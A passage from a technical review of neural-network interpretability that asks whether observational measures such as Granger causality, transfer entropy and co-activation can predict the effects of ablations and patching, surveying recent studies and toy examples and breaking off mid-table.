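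In a second test, they added random noise to the weights of some heads and gave the models problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Disturbing the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy more than disturbing random heads, and disturbing the most redundant heads reduced it the least.

These are interventions, so a common driver can't explain why performance fell. The ranking, made from recordings alone, picked out heads that mattered more than average.

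The synergistic heads may have mattered because of their layer rather than their synergy. The random heads had the same number of parameters, but the paper doesn't describe matching them by layer. The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle of the model, while the random heads come from all layers. If middle layers matter more for mathematics, ranking heads by distance from the middle might have worked equally well. Earlier research is mixed on this point. The paper cites some studies in which models could lose middle layers with little harm and others in which those layers were crucial. Comparing synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would test whether synergy itself matters.

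### Training only some of the heads

The team also tested whether training synergistic heads improves a model more than training other heads. They updated only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, choosing the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked solutions, all three gave similar results. With reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and receives rewards, updating the synergistic half led to significantly higher accuracy on MATH than updating either of the others.

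They report the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, with a correction for small samples. The advantage was about 1.4 over random heads and about 5.0 over redundant ones. Both are large by the usual standards, but each group contained only five training runs, and a rough 95 per cent interval for the first figure runs from about 0 to 2.8.

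A large g can also correspond to a small gain in accuracy. If runs of the same method typically differ by half a percentage point, a g of 1.4 is a gain of 0.7 points. Layer position could again explain the gain, because the synergistic half contains more of the middle layers.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helps models generalise and supervised fine-tuning encourages them to memorise information, which could be stored anywhere in the model. This would fit their results, but they didn't test it separately.

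### What the ranking leaves out

The scores describe pairs of heads, but the interventions tested heads without checking whether changing one head in a high-scoring pair affected the other. A small calculation shows why it is unsafe to assume that it would.

Suppose two heads each take the value 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table shows their persistent redundancy and synergy for three ways they might behave. The values follow the rule above, which Riedl and Rosas say the study used, with the minimum taken over both heads at both times.

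| Behaviour of the two heads | Does either influence the other? | Persistent redundancy | Persistent synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always equal; each repeats its own last value | No | 1 bit | 0 |
| Independent values; each repeats its own last value | No | 0 | 2 bits |
| Independent values; each copies the other's last value | Yes, completely | 0 | 2 bits |

The second and third rows have the same scores, although the heads are unconnected in one and control each other in the other. In the second row, each head gives 1 bit of information about the pair's next state. The rule counts this as 1 bit of redundancy because the amounts are equal, even though the two bits are about different things. The full calculation then assigns 2 bits to persistent synergy, and four of the other terms are negative to balance the total.

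Heads can therefore score as synergistic just because each has its own slowly changing activity, and as redundant because they rise and fall together. Some of the 16 terms measure information that starts in one head and ends up in the other, and in this example they would distinguish the second row from the third. The ranking doesn't use those terms, and even if it did, the text would still be a common driver of both heads.

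Reducing each head's output vector to its length also removes most of the information it might transmit. In the "Mrs Tindall" circuit, the early head marks a position as "preceded by Mrs". If the mark for "preceded by Mr" were a vector of the same length, the two would look the same in the recording, even though the later head would have to distinguish them.

Riedl and Rosas discuss these results in arguing that claims of emergence in AI should rest on information decomposition. Rosas was also an author of the original study. They point out that the study measured synergy only between pairs of heads, since a full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources, and so does not show what larger groups of heads do together. They also call the core "causally necessary" for abilities that require combining information. The ablations support the claim that the heads are necessary, at least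 on the tasks tested, but do not show that they are necessary because of their synergy.

Other researchers have begun using similar tools. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of decomposition to the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward layers to derive scores for "composition" and "preservation".

### When the text carries the effect

Another study of activity over generated tokens shows how easily the text itself can produce a result. In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) had GPT-2-medium write 256 tokens at a time and recorded 128 coordinates of its hidden states. They combined two measures from brain research, how long fluctuations persist and how much the coordinates' synchrony varies, into a single index. The index was higher when the model answered reasoning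 prompts than when it repeated a word, wrote very random text or had damaged layers.

This index describes the network's overall activity, not which components influence others. In the damage experiment, Ugail and Howard disrupted layers 20 to 23 but recorded layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, so the damage could affect the recorded layers only by changing which tokens the model generated.

Ugail and Howard describe the effects as propagated changes and recommend recording the damaged layers too. Giving the damaged and intact models the same text would also help anyone looking for a circuit, because it would remove any difference in the early layers.

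### Proposed tests for circuits

The Mechanistic Validity project has proposed using Granger causality and transfer entropy for circuit discovery itself. Its *Instruments* lists 58 tests for claims about neural networks and says that no test can establish a claim by itself. One of the tests is the Granger test described earlier, which uses a head in the preceding layer as a stand-in for the missing past. *C03 — Transfer Entropy* does the same with entropies instead of variances.

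*A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy* avoids the stand-in. To score a link from X to a later component Y, it conditions on every other component that could influence Y:

T(X→Y) = I(Y; X | all other possible inputs to Y).

The procedure estimates links on many random subsamples of the data and keeps those that appear in most of them. This method, called stability selection, helps remove links that arise by chance. It doesn't remove a false link caused by a common driver, because the driver is present in every subsample.

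Conditioning on so much also brings back the earlier problem that a deterministic component has no uncertainty left once we know all its inputs. Estimation would be difficult too, because the documentation's example command uses 40 prompts, while GPT-2 small has 132 heads before its last layer. Even if we summarized each head with one number, a linear regression on all of them could fit 40 observations exactly, whatever their values. Using several tokens from each prompt would provide more observations, but they wouldn't be independent.

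The project calls its program for these calculations oCSE, but its pages disagree about what the program does. A07 expands the name as "observational Causal Structure Evaluation" and then as "Observational Circuit Structure Evaluation". C03 says that the program follows perturbations from one component to the next, which would make it an intervention. *C08 — Observational Causal Sensitivity Estimation* gives a third meaning and another formula:

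score = average of (gradient² × variance of the source).

The gradient measures how strongly the target responds to a tiny change in the source. If gradients are unavailable, C08 suggests running a regression instead and using the share of the target's variance that the source explains as the score.

These two versions can give opposite answers. In the toy network where A and C are identical and B copies only A, the gradient is 1 for A and 0 for C. The variance of a fair bit is 0.25, so the gradient version correctly scores A at 0.25 and C at zero. The regression gives both heads a perfect score of 1. C08's warning that common causes can confound its scores applies to the regression. The gradient comes from the network's own computation with everything else held fixed, so it is closer to attribution patching than to Granger causality. But the gradient version gives a source that never varies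 a score of zero, even if the target depends on it.

### Optimal causation entropy

Outside this project, oCSE usually stands for optimal causation entropy, the method in the 2014 paper whose branching trees appeared earlier. Causation entropy is transfer entropy with a free choice of what to condition on. For a set of signals K, it is

C(X→Y | K) = H(Y(t) | K's past) − H(Y(t) | K's past and X's past).

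If K contains only Y, this is ordinary transfer entropy. The method looks for the smallest set of signals whose past gives as much information about Y as possible. Under the paper's assumptions, these are Y's direct causes.

The search first adds the signal that gives the most information about Y, then the one that gives the most beyond that, and continues until no signal adds a significant amount. It then goes back through the chosen signals and drops any that later additions have made unnecessary. The search usually conditions on a few signals at a time, so it needs much less data than A07's formula.

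The two methods would also differ in the toy network. A07's formula gives both A and C a score of zero because each is fully predictable from the other, whereas optimal causation entropy would select one of them and then stop, since the other adds nothing. If it broke the tie at random, it would identify the right head half the time. Combining it with stability selection wouldn't help, because each head would appear in about half the subsamples, so a threshold well above half would reject both.

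### Results so far

A07 in Mechanistic Validity acknowledges the main limitation, which is that observation can't distinguish causation from confounding by unobserved variables. It presents its graph as a list of candidates for activation patching, and proposes grading the graph by counting the links that differ from a circuit found through intervention. But the pages for these four tests report no scores for any model. The project's *Case Study* of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small rates the published evidence as "causally suggestive" on internal validity. That evidence comes from the 2022 circuit study, which relied on path patching.

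Work with a similar name often has a different aim. *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) trains a network to predict several outside time series at once, then tries to work out from the network which series helped to predict which. The method is meant to reveal links between those series, not between the network's own components.

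## Do other observational scores predict the effects of interventions?

Researchers have rarely compared lagged scores with interventions, but they have done so for several other scores, including how much information a neuron carries, how often two features are active together, and how well a classifier can read a property from an attention head. None of these scores uses time order, but they share weaknesses with Granger causality. A common driver can raise them, and redundancy can hide which component matters. Their record is therefore the best available guide to how well lagged scores might predict the effects of interventions.

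### Information flow and pruning

In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) hope that brain recordings will eventually help doctors choose where to stimulate a patient's brain. Few recordings cover enough regions at once, so they tested the idea on small artificial networks. One network used age, education and working hours from the 1994 US census to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They selected records so that two-thirds of the men had high incomes and two-thirds of the women had low ones. The network's predictions therefore revealed something about a person's sex, which they counted as bias.

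Their score develops the group's earlier idea of following one message through a system. For a neuron, the flow of information about sex is

flow = max I(sex; neuron's activation | activations of S),

where S can be any set of other neurons in the same layer, and the maximum picks the set that gives the largest value. This allows for neurons that are informative only in combination, like the two inputs of an adder. To score a connection, they multiplied the flow of the neuron it starts from by the size of the connection's weight. They calculated the flow of information about income in the same way.

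They then deleted each connection separately by setting its weight to zero, and measured the change in the network's accuracy and bias. They did this for 100 networks of each design, trained from different random starting weights. The table shows the correlation between a connection's flow and the drop in accuracy or bias after its deletion, so 1 would be perfect prediction. In the synthetic data, the protected attribute was an artificial label, and in the images of digits, it was whether the digit was odd or even.

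| Network | Connections | Income or other label: flow and drop in accuracy | Protected attribute: flow and drop in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, one hidden layer | First layer | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Synthetic data, one hidden layer | Last layer | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Census, one hidden layer | First layer | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Census, one hidden layer | Last layer | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Census, two hidden layers | First layer | 0.57 | 0.62 |
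| Census, two hidden layers | Second layer | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Census, two hidden layers | Last layer | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Digits, five hidden layers | Five layers | −0.03 to 0.19 | −0.12 to 0.09 |

At best, flow accounts for 59 per cent of the variation in the effect of deletion (0.77²). The correlations almost vanish in the last layer, probably because the two output neurons carry the same information, so deleting a connection to one leaves the other intact. They are also close to zero throughout the deepest network, where no single connection matters much.

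Venkatesh and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title, which is reasonable for choosing groups of connections or neurons. In the synthetic networks, gradually weakening those with the most bias flow relative to accuracy flow reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 2 points. In the smaller census network, doing so also worked better than weakening random ones. The researchers measured the network's final output, so these results are evidence that the chosen connections and neurons are relevant to that output, but they don't show what any neuron computes.

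The score isn't purely observational, though, because it includes the connection's weight. A connection with a tiny weight can't have much effect, whatever information its source carries, so the weight alone might explain part of the correlation. The paper doesn't test whether it does.

Calculating the scores also took more work than deleting the connections. The complete analysis of the synthetic networks took over 11 hours, although each network had only 15 connections to delete. The number of possible sets S doubles with every neuron added to the layer, so for one head in a layer of 12, there would be 2,048 sets. The extra calculation could be worthwhile in a brain, where an intervention may be irreversible.

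### Flow without effect, and effect without flow

Venkatesh and colleagues give two counterexamples to explain why they had to test the score rather than prove that it works. In one, a neuron's activation closely follows the protected attribute, but all its outgoing weights are zero, so removing it changes nothing even though its flow is large. Multiplying by the weight corrects this error. But if a neuron that follows the attribute feeds a second neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, the connection between them still has a high score and no effect on the output.

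The other counterexample is a gate. Suppose M is 0 or 1, W is 0 or −2, and both are independent and equally likely to take either value. The next neuron adds them and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative:

output = max(0, M + W).

The output equals M when W is 0 and is always 0 when W is −2. W carries no information about M, so its flow is zero. The score would therefore put W's connection at the bottom of the list, even though deleting it would make the output always equal M and raise the output's information about M from 0.31 bits to 1 bit.

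Such gates may be common in transformers, because one head can affect where a later head attends without carrying the information the later head copies.

### Similar features in neighbouring layers

Observation should save the most effort with sparse autoencoder features, because there are so many possible connections. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared every feature in each layer of GPT-2 small with every feature in the next, about six billion pairs. They used ten million tokens of text and four measures of similarity: the correlation between the two features' activations, how often the later feature was active when the earlier one was (sufficiency), how often the earlier was active when the later one was (necessity), and how often both were active when at least one was (Jaccard similarity).

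Balcells and colleagues sampled about 1,100 pairs of features for each similarity measure, spread evenly across the range of similarity. In each pair, they set the earlier feature to zero and measured the average change in the later one. More similar pairs showed larger effects on average for every measure, although the relationship was weakest for Jaccard similarity. They call the measures "at least weak indicators" of the causal effect. They plot the effects without giving a correlation coefficient, so we can't compare the strength of this relationship with the figures for information flow.

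This experiment tests connection, since it measures the effect on a later feature rather than on the model's answer. But many of the strongest connections may be uninteresting. For example, a feature for the word "panic" has a near-copy in each of the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 from one layer to the next. The residual stream carries the feature's direction forward, so removing the feature from one layer will usually weaken its copy in the next.

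A circuit diagram is more useful for features that the model has newly computed, but similarity is harder to interpret for those features. One feature in layer 2 responds to mentions of Estonia. When it is active, two features in layer 1 are almost always active too, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonia. Balcells and colleagues note that this resembles an AND gate, in which the later feature activates only if both earlier ones do. But the word "Estonia" could also activate all three features separately, as the shared input did for heads A, B and C in the earlier toy network.

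The experiment also provides little evidence about connections that the measures miss. Nearly all of the six billion pairs have a similarity close to zero, but the sample included few pairs from the bottom of the range. If one in 100,000 of the dissimilar pairs had a real connection, there would be about 60,000 of these connections, and a sample of this size would probably contain none.

### An overlap that chance can explain

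*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) appears to show much closer agreement between observation and intervention. Kendiukhov studied Geneformer, a transformer that reads the gene activity of a single cell instead of text, ablating 120 sparse autoencoder features one at a time in 200 cells and recording which features in later layers changed. This produced 52,116 connections that passed the study's thresholds for size and consistency.

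Kendiukhov had previously mapped which features in the same model tend to be active together. Between 91 and 95 per cent of the features that responded to ablation were also targets in this co-activation map, and Kendiukhov concludes that the agreement validates both methods.

However, the co-activation map includes nearly every feature as a target, so a random selection of the 4,608 features in each layer would overlap with the map about as much as the causal targets do.

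| Layers compared | Overlap expected for random features | Overlap for features that responded to ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| 5 and 11 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 and 17 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

The two maps also have no source features in common, because Kendiukhov chose the sources for biological annotation in one and for frequent co-activation in the other. We therefore can't check whether any individual connection appears in both. The ablations are evidence for the connections in the causal map, but the comparison doesn't show whether co-activation could have found them.

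### Encoding a property without controlling it

A second study of Geneformer, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), did compare observation and intervention for the same features. It examined 14 features that were more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. If these features help the model represent a cell as mature, amplifying them in an immature cell should make the output look more mature.

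When Kendiukhov multiplied each feature's activation by five, the output moved towards maturity on average for only five of the 14 features. The strength of the original association was a poor predictor of the average shift, with a correlation of only about 0.13, calculated from the published values. A feature's layer was more informative. All three features in the last layer moved every cell towards maturity, while all four in layer 11 moved cells away from it on average. Features in the last layer act almost directly on the output, whereas later layers can change or reverse the effect of earlier features. The shifts were small, but they are evidence that the features are relevant to the output, even though the observational score didn't predict the direction of their effects.

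Attention heads in language models show a similar gap. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) recorded each head in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 12B at the end of a maths question, before the model began to answer. It found that most heads contained information about whether the answer would be correct.

Inference-time intervention, an existing method, picks the heads from which a classifier can best predict whether an answer will be correct, then pushes their activations towards the values that usually precede a correct answer. Dutta and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. On the MATH-500 benchmark, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 55.2 to 30.6 per cent. Pushing these heads therefore changed many answers, but mostly for the worse. The comparison may be unfair to the older method, however. The paper describes these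 as the method's best results, although reducing the push to zero would have restored the original accuracy.

COMPASS uses the model's weights to estimate how a push on each head would change the first word of the answer. Heads score higher if they favour words that usually begin correct answers. Pushing the eight highest-scoring heads in the final layers raised accuracy in all nine combinations. In a separate test of Llama on MATH-500, accuracy was 40.8 per cent without a push, 41.1 per cent when eight random heads were pushed and 45.0 per cent when the chosen heads were pushed. The random heads came from the same layer as the chosen ones, so layer position can't explain the difference, although it might in the synergistic-core ablations.

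The random heads had almost no net effect, even though correctness is decodable from most heads. The chosen heads are relevant to the answer, but this doesn't mean they compute whether it is correct. In one example, correct answers tended to begin with "To" and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. After the push, models often wrote out a short solution instead of answering immediately. The heads may therefore control whether the model writes out a solution, which makes a correct answer more likely.

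Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found a weak link between encoding and control even in the indirect-object task, whose circuit researchers already knew. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small and looked for features that were much more active when a particular name was the right answer than when it was the wrong one. Ablating such a feature reduced the logit difference, which averaged 3.73 in the intact model, by about 0.7. The features mattered, but the most selective ones tended to have the smallest effects (r = −0.56). When Munigety ablated 15 of them together, the model still gave the right name on 98 per cent of test prompts. With so few features, the negative correlation could be partly due to chance, but ranking them by selectivity would not have put the most important ones first.

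### The same match, a different effect

Researchers often name a feature after the inputs that activate it most strongly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a network may not use a feature that we can describe well. They also cite a study in which sparse autoencoders with directions that had barely moved from random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

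Two features can even have almost identical scores and very different causal results. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) showed this in a toy network that compressed 32 features into eight dimensions. Bal designed the features and so knew their true directions. Bal trained sparse autoencoders on the network, matched each feature to the closest direction in the dictionary, and ablated that dictionary entry. The causal score was the change in the matched feature's output divided by the average change in the other features' outputs.

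The closeness of the match had a correlation with the logarithm of the causal score of 0.86 in a well-trained dictionary and 0.47 in a poorly trained one. These correlations exclude the worst failures, which are entries that were never active when their feature was present. Such entries made up 2 of the 22 close matches in the well-trained dictionary and 3 of the 18 in the poorly trained one.

The two failures in the good dictionary had almost perfect matches, with similarities above 0.999. In one case, the toy network had stored features 1 and 8 as opposite directions along the same line. The autoencoder learned one entry for that line, and the entry matched both features because the standard matching method ignores a direction's sign. But the entry's activation can't be negative, so it responded only to feature 1. Ablating it affected feature 1 about 535 times as much as the average other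 feature and had no effect on feature 8.

This experiment tests whether a dictionary entry is connected to a feature's output. Bal also ran it on a published sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a close match, and one of those matches was inactive when its concept was present.

### Two effects of one cause

An observational pattern can also track a behaviour closely because something else produces both. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements, with instructions either to judge them honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones in every layer. The two resulting directions were almost parallel in early layers, began rotating apart at about layer 9, and were nearly opposite by the later layers.

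The rotation begins long before the model produces its answer, so it could be the process that creates the lie. To test this, Yang and colleagues replaced head activations in the honest runs with averages from the lying runs. Replacing a handful of heads, mostly in middle layers, reproduced most of the change in the model's answers. As they replaced more heads, both the rotation and the tendency to lie increased. Replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect on either.

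The patching shows that these heads are relevant to lying, but it doesn't show that the rotation is. The heads might change the answer by rotating the true-false direction, or they might cause the rotation and the change in answer separately. Yang and colleagues conclude only that the rotation and the behaviour seem to have a common cause. We could tell which is true by patching the heads while keeping the direction as it was in the honest run.

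The rotation may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the later layers represent the word the model is about to say. Under honest instructions, the model answers "True" to a true statement and "False" to a false one. Instructions to lie reverse these answers, so the direction between them would reverse too. The researchers excluded runs in which the model failed to follow its instructions, so the answers were reversed in every lying run they analysed.

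### When a score works as a filter

A score with a modest correlation can still help researchers choose which components to test first. Its usefulness depends on how rare real connections are and how many of them the score misses.

In the second Geneformer study, Kendiukhov ablated all 4,065 features that were active often enough in one layer and measured the effects in three later layers. About 2.5 per cent of possible pairs passed the thresholds for a connection, so we would expect 25,000 connections in a million such pairs. Suppose the tenth of pairs with the highest scores contains 60 per cent of those connections. Testing only those 100,000 pairs would find 15,000 connections, raising the success rate from 2.5 to 15 per cent. That would greatly help somebody looking for a few examples to study, but missing the other 10,000 connections would be a serious problem for somebody who wants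 the complete circuit. If the score is based on shared information, the missed connections will tend to be disproportionately gates.

A filter also saves less computation than we might expect from the number of pairs, because we can ablate one feature and measure every later feature in the same run. Kendiukhov's experiment covered about 56 million pairs with 4,065 ablations, each repeated in 20 cells, and took 17.7 hours. For the six billion pairs in GPT-2 small, we would need about 270,000 ablations, each over enough text to activate the feature. A filter reduces this number only if it eliminates every possible target for some source features.

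Observation is most reliable for ruling out the effects of ablation. If a feature is already zero on every prompt in a test, setting it to zero can't change anything on those prompts. In Bal's toy network, recording whether the matched entries were active would have identified all the inert matches. Other interventions could still have an effect, though. Bal could still change feature 8's output by switching on the entry that never responded to it.

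Including the network's weights seems to help when ranking the remaining candidates. The pruning study and COMPASS both used the weights, and both beat random selection. Their scores are closer to estimates of an intervention's effect than to a Granger test.

Redundancy remains a problem even with a good ranking, because near-copies of the same signal will receive similar scores. In Geneformer, ablating three features from the same biological pathway together had, on average, only 59 per cent of the sum of their separate effects. A shortlist may therefore contain several versions of one signal while leaving out others that the circuit needs. Ablating the shortlisted components in groups as well as individually can reveal this overlap, but it can't recover components that the filter removed.

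## When could observation be enough, and how should it be tested?

All the observational scores so far left something out, such as another signal or additional lags. A defender of observation could reply that an analyst should use everything available. In a neural network, we can record every component and we know which ones come first, so it should be possible to adjust for all the other causes and calculate the effect of one component on another.

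### Adjusting for other causes

There is a theorem behind this argument. As Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, explain, if we have observed every variable in a known causal graph, the recordings determine the effect of any variable on any other, subject to a condition described below. In the simplest case, X affects Y and a third variable Z affects both. The effect is then

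P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z),

where the sum runs over the values of Z. We compare cases that share the same Z, then average over how common each Z is.

Suppose half of our prompts are formal and half informal, and head A is on in 80 per cent of the formal prompts and 20 per cent of the informal ones. Turning A on raises the chance that a later head B is on from 70 to 90 per cent in formal prompts and from 30 to 50 per cent in informal ones, so A's true effect is 20 percentage points. A simple comparison gives 44 points, because B is on in 82 per cent of all prompts with A on and 38 per cent of those with A off. Adjusting for style, by giving formal and informal prompts equal weight, changes these figures to 70 and 50 per cent, which gives the correct difference of 20 points.

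The method rests on two main assumptions. The first is that no unrecorded variable affects both X and Y. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes this assumption as untestable in practice, but we can satisfy it in a neural network by recording everything. The second is positivity, also called overlap, which means that X must take each of its values for every value of Z. Positivity is the main worry in a neural network, rather than unrecorded variables as in most fields.

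Suppose A is on in every formal prompt and off in every informal one, while B is on in 90 per cent of formal prompts and 30 per cent of informal ones. The 60-point gap could come entirely from A, entirely from style, or from any mixture of the two. Separating the two with the formula requires knowing how often B is on in informal prompts with A on, but there are no such prompts, and collecting more data of the same kind won't produce any.

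Chen and Darwiche note that positivity can conflict with some variables being exact functions of others. In a transformer, this conflict arises for every pair of heads A and B. To isolate the link from A to B, we would have to hold fixed everything else that B reads from the residual stream, but this would also fix A, as with fully conditioned transfer entropy.

Most of what is in the stream may not affect B, though. If replacing "opened" with "read" changed A's output and nothing else that affects B, those two prompts would be a natural experiment on the link. But we would need B's weights or an intervention to know what affects B.

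A regression will usually return an estimate of A's effect even without positivity, because it assumes that the effect has the same form everywhere, including in combinations of activations that never occurred. CircuitLasso makes an assumption of this kind and still did well on known circuits, so the assumption isn't always bad, but we can't determine from the recordings when it is.

Determinism can also make a causal question easier to answer. Chen and Darwiche prove that some effects become identifiable once we know that certain variables are exact functions of their causes. Their procedure removes those variables from the graph. It could help identify the effect of a word on the model's answer, but it removes the variables that make up a circuit.

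### Adding noise

If each component had some random variation of its own, positivity would no longer be a problem. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) describes a result that recordings alone determine the whole causal graph if each variable is a smooth function of its direct causes plus independent noise and some further conditions hold.

We could give a transformer this property by adding a small random number to each head's output. In the earlier toy network, heads A and C both output x, and B copies A. If we add independent noise to A and C before B reads them, B's output will include A's noise but not C's. A regression of B on both heads then gives A a coefficient of 1 and C a coefficient of 0. Without the noise, no amount of recording could show which head B copies, because A and C would always be equal.

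But adding noise is an intervention, because the experimenter sets part of each head's output. It amounts to a randomised experiment on all the heads at once. This is efficient, but the noise from other heads makes each effect harder to measure, and large amounts of noise push the network into unusual states. With very little noise, B's response is the gradient multiplied by the noise, and a backward pass calculates the gradient without random sampling. Noise is therefore most useful where gradients mislead, for example when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token.

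Dropout has a similar effect during training. Recordings made with dropout on would suit a Granger test much better than recordings of the finished model. An analyst who had only those recordings would still be using data from an experiment, though someone else had run it.

### Networks that agree until somebody intervenes

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower limit on the error rate of any purely observational method. If two explanations both fit the recordings perfectly but disagree about some share of the possible interventions, the method's expected error rate on interventions is, in the worst case, at least half that share, however many recordings it has. In the toy network, "B copies A" and "B copies C" disagree about all three interventions in the earlier table, so the limit is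 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin.

They also tested image classifiers on pictures of three handwritten digits, in which the hue of the ink varied with the digit's size. After training on 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from labels based on the digits' shapes 26 per cent of the time. Labels based on hue differed from the shape-based labels just as often, which suggests that the networks were using colour.

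Their remedy is to choose an intervention for which the remaining explanations predict different results, run it, discard the explanations that predicted wrongly, and repeat until no permitted intervention can separate those that remain. This took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. When each intervention has a yes-or-no result, separating five explanations takes at least three interventions in the worst case, which is the number the toy network needed.

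By the same stopping rule, observation is enough when all the explanations that fit the recordings predict the same result for every intervention we care about. This requires a short list of candidate explanations that includes the correct one. Some of the classifiers bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, and the procedure could then certify a wrong explanation without warning. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69 per cent of these wrong certifications.

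Interventions don't guarantee a single explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then listed every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. They also tried to match two candidate algorithms to the network by swapping activations between inputs, and found 159 perfect matches in total. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. It is unclear how these two effects combine in a language model, which is much larger and trained on far more tasks.

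Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend stating what quantity a claim concerns, which interventions it covers, and which other explanations the evidence can't rule out. For a Granger link between two heads, the quantity is a reduction in prediction error, and the claim covers no interventions. The evidence can't rule out any other wiring that would produce the same recordings, so few people who stated all this would call the link a circuit.

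### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a more serious form of the same problem. Many methods, including sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state what the explanation should predict, report its uncertainty and compare it with explicit alternatives, such as the same analysis on a randomised network.

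The comparison works as follows. Run the method on the trained network and record how well the explanation fits. Then randomise the weights B times, repeat the whole analysis each time, and count how many randomised networks fit at least as well. The p-value is

p = (1 + number that fit at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

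The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat chance at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did so only at the middle layers. For the latitude and longitude of places, probes on the trained model (Pythia-160M) clearly beat those on its randomised versions by the final layers, but the trained model's token embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variance. In each case, much of the information the probe found was already in the input, and random layers preserved some of it.

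Granger scores are likely to have the same weakness, since text is predictable and every component responds to it. Unlike the dead salmon, however, an untrained network has parts that influence one another, because its heads read from the residual stream, even though they do nothing useful. A positive Granger score between two untrained heads could therefore reflect a real connection. It would be wrong to interpret that score as evidence of a learned circuit, but we would have to patch the untrained network too to check whether the connection is real.

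The paper calls the comparison with random networks a low bar and describes a deeper problem, which is that several explanations can fit equally well. In its example, two components both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Each component alone is a perfect circuit, and so are both together. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two single-component circuits are equally good. Setting either component to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, so this intervention shows that both components affect it.

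### Networks with known circuits

A fair test of predictive precedence should start with transformers whose circuits we already know. One source is Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights. The resulting network implements the program by construction, but it is unlike a trained one. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of its weights and activations are zero.

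Their benchmark contains 86 small, more realistic transformers. For each of 85, they trained a new network to follow a Tracr program. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and rewarded the network for responding as the program would. They also swapped activations in components outside the intended circuit and penalised any change in the output. The last network implements a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

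Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC and attribution patching with integrated gradients did about equally well. Plain attribution patching did poorly, possibly because training had left the networks with very small gradients. So a method can fail on these networks because of how they were made.

Observational methods might instead score too high. Gupta and colleagues say their training makes components outside the circuit constant on the task's inputs, so a Granger test would leave them out automatically. In an ordinary language model, most irrelevant components vary with the text. A harder test would add decoys, such as a head that copies a real component's output into a part of the residual stream that no later component reads. A good method should include the real component and leave out the copy.

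We could also test whether a method distinguishes two algorithms for the same task. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. They made 100 transformers for each program and compared the networks' activations. On a scale from 0 to 1, different sorting programs had an average similarity of 0.43, while sorting and duplicate-finding programs had a similarity of 0.01.

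Recordings worked here, although Sun and Toneva used interventions to produce the variants they compared. The recordings showed only that two networks work differently, which is easier than identifying which components are connected in either. A Granger test on the same 600 networks should find similar connections in variants of one program and different connections in different programs.

### Controls, baselines and scoring

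Tests on small networks can't establish how a method would perform on an ordinary language model, so the next step would be to test it on GPT-2 small. Each of the four controls in the table removes a different source of prediction.

| Control | What it removes | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|
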